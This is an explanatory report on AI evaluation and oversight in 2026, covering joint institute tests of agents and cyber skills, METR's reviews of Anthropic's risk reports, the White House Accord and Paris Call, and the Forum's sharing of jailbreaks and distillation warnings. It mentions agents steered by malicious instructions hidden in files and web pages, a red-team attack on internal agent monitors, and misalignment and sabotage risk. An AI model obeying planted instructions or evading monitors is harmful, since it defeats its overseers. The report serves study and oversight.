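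Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, at about 40% for the two models together, but not for every model or type of task.

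An agent can have a low pass rate because it uses its tools badly, even if it is not dangerous. Agents that could not work their tools also failed the vague but harmless tasks, and such breakdowns affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Lack of skill can also make an agent look safe. Malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages worked less well in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were bad at following instructions in Farsi, since many of their tool calls failed, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. If so, testers who report only passes and failures could miss a growing danger.

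Two AI judges marked the same records as the human reviewers. Model C disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually too lenient, except in Mandarin Chinese. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge recognised that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

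These errors are large for such a small test. For Model C, the judge and the human disagreed on an average of about 36 of 156 tasks, while a two-point difference between two languages is only about three tasks. Chance alone could move a pass rate of 46% by about eight points either way, and the team ran each combination of model and language only once. The human labels were also imperfect, since reviewers disagreed over, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

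In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles (Cybench) and 79 easier ones (InterCode). Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The teams started from common settings, with ten attempts per puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score.

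Most of the changes to the test setup mattered less than the teams had expected. Asking the models to reason step by step brought no significant gain. When the testers removed one of the main tools, the agents usually found a way around it, for example by running system commands from inside a Python program. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one comparison, Model E solved about 68% of the tasks in InterCode and 11% of those in Cybench. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from the lowest to the highest setting cut Model E's average InterCode score by about 39% but changed Model F's little. The report's closing summary swaps the two models' names when it describes this result, and UK AISI's short version repeats the error.

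Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. Running each puzzle only once would therefore have produced a partly accidental list of the puzzles each model could solve. Five attempts removed much of the uncertainty in the overall score, and another five removed little more.

Doubling Model E's token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though the model had used up its original budget on about 81% of its failed attempts. It mostly repeated itself with the extra tokens. Seah and colleagues warned that this result might not hold for stronger models, and AISI's later finding about computing caps suggests they were right.

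Some of the puzzles were faulty. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and that error alone spoiled four attempts out of ten. The analysts found it by reading the transcripts. Comparing institutes' scores would not have revealed it, because it would have made the model look weaker in the same way at every institute that used the puzzle.

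### What the members agreed and left open

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Report methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- Match the settings to the purpose, whether that is best-case or everyday performance.
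- Check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Give uncertainty estimates and test under realistic conditions.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of these points, and several follow directly from the joint exercises. The members had more trouble with practical questions. They did not settle the role of risk models, what to prioritise when resources are limited, which details to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

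Individual institutes have since proposed answers to some of these questions. According to UK AISI's July update, the French institute recommends starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions about chemical and biological weapons.

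The Network also finished its first guidance document in July, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) builds on American draft guidance and is written for outside testers. It deals with the problem behind the pilot's reading-comprehension scores by separating marking from prompting. Under the guidance, testers should mark every model's answers by the same rules, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to see its best performance. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only from the rest, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions used for the score. If an AI judge marks the answers, people should check a representative sample of its decisions.

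The document does not cover tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something. These include many of the tests that matter most for severe risks. The members plan to work on agents next, a year after their exercise showed how hard agents are to test. Time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at METR's November doubling time.

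Joint exercises have been much better at improving testing methods than at judging new models. The pilot and the language exercise tested only open models, which anyone could already examine, and the report on agents does not name the models it tested. Governments could not have used either of the later reports to decide whether a particular product was safe. But the exercises exposed errors that an institute working alone could easily have missed, and gave members access to language skills that few have in-house.

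That preparation could save time when a new model arrives. Institutes that have already agreed on the prompts, the marking and the number of attempts can spend the days before release testing the model instead of arguing about methods. They would still need to get the model in time, and membership of the Network does not entitle them to it.

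## Outside reviewers and auditors of AI companies

National institutes mostly test models. Outside reviewers, which are non-government bodies such as research non-profits and audit firms, can also examine the company behind a model, including its internal data and whether it keeps its promises. They have no legal powers, so their agreement with the company determines what they can see and publish. METR has worked with Anthropic on this basis since 2025 and has published enough about the terms to show how such a review works.

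### What the company and the reviewer agree

The reviewer and the company first agree on the scope, which may be one model, one chapter of a safety report or a broad question about the company. Some reviewers test models, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An audit of a company instead checks whether it has kept its own promises. If a company has promised to monitor how its staff use unreleased models, an auditor would ask for the monitoring records, find out who reads the alerts, and check what happened after the last serious one. A company can ignore its own rules even if its model does well in every test, and it can release a dangerous model without breaking any promises if those promises were weak.

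Some work falls between testing and auditing. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents internally. Another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

Outside reviewers get different levels of access. In the lightest reviews, they only read a document. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and could use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

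Reviewers have to keep most of what they see confidential, which makes them a target, and each additional reviewer with deep access gives attackers another way in. In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March. In May, a second group probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

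The last terms concern publication. For a review that METR published on 20 October, Anthropic had the right to redact any part or veto the whole thing. For its two publications of 5 November, METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. 春夏冬 reports that under the new arrangement Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis. This is an improvement, because if a company vetoes an unfavourable review, the public may never learn it exists.

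### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reads a fuller private version and publishes its opinion of the argument. The arrangement began with a pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers compared drafts with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR also acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

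The next review took about a month. METR (2026) assessed an 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on 3 March, and published its review on 12 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revised version, and promised a new review if any differences affected its opinion. Reviewers need to check for such differences because their approval could otherwise be attached to a version they never read.

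METR was much more critical in May, saying that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating the company's research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, and METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

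Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. The contents list sets out the chapter's argument as eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The chapter also includes a review by Claude.

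METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report because they had started before the company offered employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

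The reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict, since a risk that is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the private version. Anthropic redacted nothing in their review, and they made only minor changes after its feedback. But the examples stayed private, so readers cannot judge how much weaker they make the monitoring look.

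### How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's November assessment of this question took far more work. The answer matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix each model's problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw internal figures on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. For those models, METR therefore relied largely on data that Anthropic supplied.

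METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number:

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
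|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about this. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

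Internal data visibly changed the estimate. The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with the Mythos models. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed "plausible". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of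 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but it gave readers the wrong impression, and nobody outside the company could have known that without the private version.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and its expectations of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR published its review 113 days after the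 date of the models it covered. At the rate METR estimated in November, time horizons roughly double in that time.

### What a reader can check

Readers can check some of the public reasoning. They can see how much the estimate changes when METR varies the analysis, and they can compare the trend with benchmark results for released models. METR also lists in a table which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is a serious gap because the conclusion about next year depends heavily on that analysis.

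METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers could more easily take METR's word for a simple fact, such as a test score. They have more need to see evidence that experts might reasonably interpret differently, but because it is redacted, they have to accept the judgement of a small team.

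Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers move faster. That is hard to dismiss in a report about AI development moving too fast, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR's work does not always involve redactions on this scale. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, none of the four had redacted anything important to the conclusions. Detailed figures on how a company trains its models are probably much more useful to a competitor than most evidence about how its agents behave.

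### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (for Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four commitments and no new legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

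It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force:

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
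| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports | Companies aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a year for the first findings. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. Each company sets its own standards, so a good audit result could mean only that the standards were easy to meet. Still, the accord gives companies that have never had an outside auditor a reason to hire one, and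 it will be harder for a named board committee to claim it didn't know about a problem.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron presented on 9 November, covers outside testing in more general terms. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed it. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". Macron described the aim in considerably stronger terms, as independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models.

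The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It contains no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, so if an outside tester found a dangerous capability, there would be no agreed level at which the company must stop. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call. The accord is more concrete on auditing, while the Paris Call has the advantage of involving several governments and some smaller developers.

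### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason to go easy on it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, an outside evaluator. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. In accounting, having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be a conflict of interest.

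The complaint about payment doesn't fit METR well. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of the models, mostly for data analysis. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. What it wrote in May and November wasn't especially gentle, either. The complaint about size is stronger. Two and a half people spent eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, studying one question at one company.

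Dependence on access is harder to avoid. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But a reviewer who needs internal data always depends on the company to some extent, and METR would lose much of its value to the public if Anthropic ended its access. So far Anthropic has responded to criticism by giving METR more access. That is encouraging, but Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny. A company that hires an auditor only to meet the accord's deadline may look for one that asks fewer questions.

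Accreditation would help with some of this. An accrediting body could require technical skill, ban certain financial and personal ties, and remove auditors who do careless work. A proposed industry authority would take on this role. Evaluators have started to work on their own conditions, and a progress report by METR (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. But accreditation only sets a minimum. Companies that can choose among accredited auditors can still pick the most lenient, and an industry-funded accrediting body has its own conflict of interest.

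With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and its managers would assign the auditors. Provided that the companies did not control the fund, an auditor could then report bad news without losing its fee or its next contract. The companies would still control access, so the rules would also have to specify what an auditor is entitled to see.

A duty to publish would let outsiders judge the auditor. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, not for METR. Publication also helps competitors learn from each other's safety work, which they rarely manage to do in private.

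Cotra also doubts that auditing is the most urgent task. Most company safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have reviewers produce new evidence, as scientists do. These doubts are a good reason not to expect much from the first audits under the accord, though auditors can already check simple promises, such as having a monitoring team or reporting to the board.

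Publication seems the most useful first remedy, because it needs no new institution and makes weak auditing visible. A minimum duty could copy METR's November terms, under which the company may redact material but the reviewer must say where, and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing. Some evidence would still be too sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz, who accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then have other experts read the evidence in confidence, so METR would no longer be the only outside body to have judged it.

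## Sharing warnings about threats and vulnerabilities

An outside review of an AI company takes weeks or months, which is too long when someone is already exploiting a flaw. Companies therefore also warn each other directly, usually in private and before any legal duty to report applies. American AI companies share these warnings mainly under an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Cybersecurity has older channels that reach many more organisations.

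### The path of a warning

Suppose a company's monitoring staff notice forty accounts sending similar, oddly worded questions about growing a dangerous virus. The wording is a jailbreak, and the company's model has answered some of the questions. The company can block the accounts and adjust its filters that day, but the users can open accounts with another company, where the same jailbreak may also work.

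Companies may be slow to notice a threat, because a group that spreads its questions across several of them can look like an ordinary customer to each. Once a company notices, someone has to decide whether to warn the others. A researcher who wants to phone a counterpart at another company usually has to ask the lawyers first. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the law is too unclear for company lawyers to give general approval for such contacts, and the prospect of a long legal review can stop busy researchers from asking at all.

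Next, staff remove what they cannot send, such as customers' personal data, plans for unreleased models and dangerous biological information. These cuts can easily remove what makes a warning useful. Staff can safely report that "a role-playing prompt gets past biological safeguards", but this gives the recipient little to test. With the full prompt, the recipient could check its own model within minutes, but the prompt is an information hazard.

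Companies can sometimes compare prompts without showing each other the text. Just Security cites a suggestion from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that companies exchange "hashed prompts" along with details of suspicious accounts and networks. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and matching codes show that two companies received the same prompt. But changing one letter of a prompt produces a completely different code with an ordinary hash, so an attacker can avoid a match by rewording each prompt.

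The recipient then has to get the warning to the right team, reproduce the attack and fix the problem. The maker of widely used software can often fix a flaw with one patch for everyone. But AI companies have different models and filters, so each may need its own fix, and retraining a model will take longer than adding a filter. The sender won't know whether the warning helped unless the recipient reports back.

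At METR's November doubling time, time horizons grow by less than 5% in a week, so the main harm from a week's delay is the extra answers the attacker gets.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum was founded in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure channels between companies, governments and others. It began with material that its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on hostile users, the Forum helped to notify researchers at other firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its staff spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of a fuller arrangement. All the member firms, now six, then signed it.

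The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, or corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
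| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous action |

Companies in other industries also exchange the first two kinds of information. The third is more unusual because a company that reports a dangerous new capability also tells its competitors how good its model is. The agreement tries to deal with this by limiting how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. For example, a member may design a new test, improve its monitoring, or generate artificial training data to correct a known weakness. It may not use the warning to improve its product in other ways. That restriction would be hard to enforce, because the member's engineers will still know what a rival has shown to be possible.

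The Forum also says it built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It gives few details about how these systems work.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had used some of this information to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

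The public evidence that the agreement works is the Forum's own account, which contains no counts. Readers can't tell how many warnings members exchanged, how long the warnings took to arrive, or how many recipients had the same flaw and fixed it. The Forum has good reasons to keep the warnings secret, but it could publish these totals without revealing any jailbreaks.

The Forum's limited membership is the other obvious weakness. In August, Just Security pointed out that the Forum's members did not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any start-ups or smaller companies. An attacker blocked by all six members can therefore move to a company that never received the warning. The Forum said in February that it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. But sharing with more companies would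 also increase the risk that a jailbreak leaks.

Sharing with governments has also moved slowly. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House of Representatives subcommittee on 4 June that the latest models' skill at hacking followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. He argued that any surprise among politicians should be a "wake-up call". Such surprise also suggests that the existing channels had failed to get important knowledge from the companies to policymakers.

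Meserole wanted Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones. Many companies already have their own voluntary links to the government, including to CAISI. Meserole also asked for clearer rules on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and on when the government might have to disclose what a company tells it in confidence. A company may hold back a warning if a journalist or competitor could later obtain it.

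### Cooperation against distillation

The best-known use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of service, typically by sending huge numbers of questions through many accounts and training on the answers.

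Model copying is hard for one company to detect alone. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to a separate Just Security article. In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described such campaigns against their models. On 6 April Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect these campaigns. Later that month the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

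The cooperation may have been more limited than Bloomberg's headline suggested. Just Security quotes Meserole telling Congress that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running large extraction campaigns since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of their development strategy, as Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, reports. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. MeriTalk lists their three recommendations to American companies:

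- Get better at detecting unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use.
- Subtly alter the answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is worth less.
- Share more intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and the resellers that give customers access to several models at once.

The third recommendation goes beyond the Forum's agreement, because many cloud platforms and resellers are not members. These platforms and resellers may be the only ones who can see that accounts at three different AI companies belong to the same customer. The second recommendation could mislead independent researchers, who also send models thousands of automated questions and might be mistaken for distillers. If a company secretly made their answers worse, they could conclude that the model was less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it was.

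Fighting distillation serves the companies' commercial interests. American officials estimate that it costs the companies billions of dollars in lost profits a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). There is also a safety argument for fighting distillation, because it copies a model's abilities without reliably copying its safeguards. If the company that made the copy releases it for anyone to download, nobody can monitor its users or cut them off, and users can cheaply train away any remaining refusals.

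Meserole told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut this lead to between 4 and 6 months. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills between closed models and models anyone can download also narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. A longer gap gives defenders more time to repair their systems before criminals get the same tools. But neither comparison shows how much of the change came from distillation. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

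China's embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. Reuters reported that, in talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is a standard technique, but this defense does not address the complaint about disguised accounts and broken terms of service.

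The cooperation seems to serve both safety and profit, with the balance depending on what the companies protect. Safety is a strong reason to protect a model's skill at finding software flaws, but a much weaker reason to protect its ability to write marketing copy. A company mainly concerned with safety would guard the dangerous answers most closely, while one mainly concerned with revenue would guard everything customers pay for.

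### Why competition law makes companies cautious

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever the reason for them, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

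A company that sends a rival a jailbreak is probably safe under antitrust law's rule of reason. The legal risk is greater when a warning reveals business plans. Suppose one company tells another that it will delay its next model until March because the model is dangerously good at hacking. If the rival delays its own model as well, the two may appear to have agreed to restrict output, which courts can treat as illegal without considering the reasons. Just Security adds that public safety arguments do poorly even under the rule of reason. A company that loses an antitrust suit may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

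Companies also have less official reassurance than they once did. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, but had issued no guidance on AI security by August. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act relaxes the rules for joint research, but it generally requires a formal arrangement, so it is little help to researchers who need to talk the same day. It also excludes agreements to restrict output.

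How much competition law holds companies back is uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from people who want the law changed, including AI companies. The Just Security article supports a change too, and its authors' institute advised on a bill to make one. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer outside the AI companies, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

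Competition law seems to slow the sharing of warnings and narrow what companies discuss, but not to stop the sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Forum's members exchange jailbreaks. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and described this work as more important than winning an exemption (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Competition law is a much greater obstacle to a joint delay than to sharing warnings.

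A bill from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would exempt both. They submitted a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July. They introduced the separate bill ten days later, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record of 13 July 2026, lists six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, serious damage to infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Under the amendment, systematic questioning "designed to distill" a model counts as unauthorised access, which would settle whether companies may discuss distillation.

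To qualify for the exemption, companies must share the information only to deal with one of the listed risks, and must have internal controls to stop staff from using it for anything else. A company that is sued must prove that it acted in good faith. Companies that want to coordinate a delay must first notify the Attorney General in writing. According to Just Security, the Department of Justice could also ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risk worse.

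The provisions on delay are looser in two ways. The amendment states that the exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, but it does not repeat this for coordinated delays. It also exempts the notices to the Attorney General from disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn that the largest companies had agreed to hold back their models.

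Joint delays became the centre of the argument in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration to requests for a broad exemption. A "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

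These suspicions are reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could protect the companies already ahead. The suspicions apply much less to sharing information about jailbreaks. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so the FTC may be more willing to issue new guidance than to support an exemption. Congress could also pass the sharing provisions without the ones on delay.

The fate of the amendment is unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Kitson thought AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) featured continuing debate over whether companies needed an exemption, clearer guidance or neither.

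### What cybersecurity's sharing centres offer

The same argument arose in cybersecurity a decade earlier. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about competition law. That April, the agencies announced that the law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. The act exempts such sharing between companies from competition law and gives them other protection from liability.

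Getting from guidance to a statute took 20 months. At METR's November doubling time, time horizons grow nearly fiftyfold in that period.

Much everyday sharing happens through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which serves one sector, such as water or banking. A centre collects warnings from its members and from government and sends them to everyone in the sector who might need them. A small water company with no security researchers can learn about an attack from a larger company. The Forum is much smaller, and its members are companies that already have expert staff.

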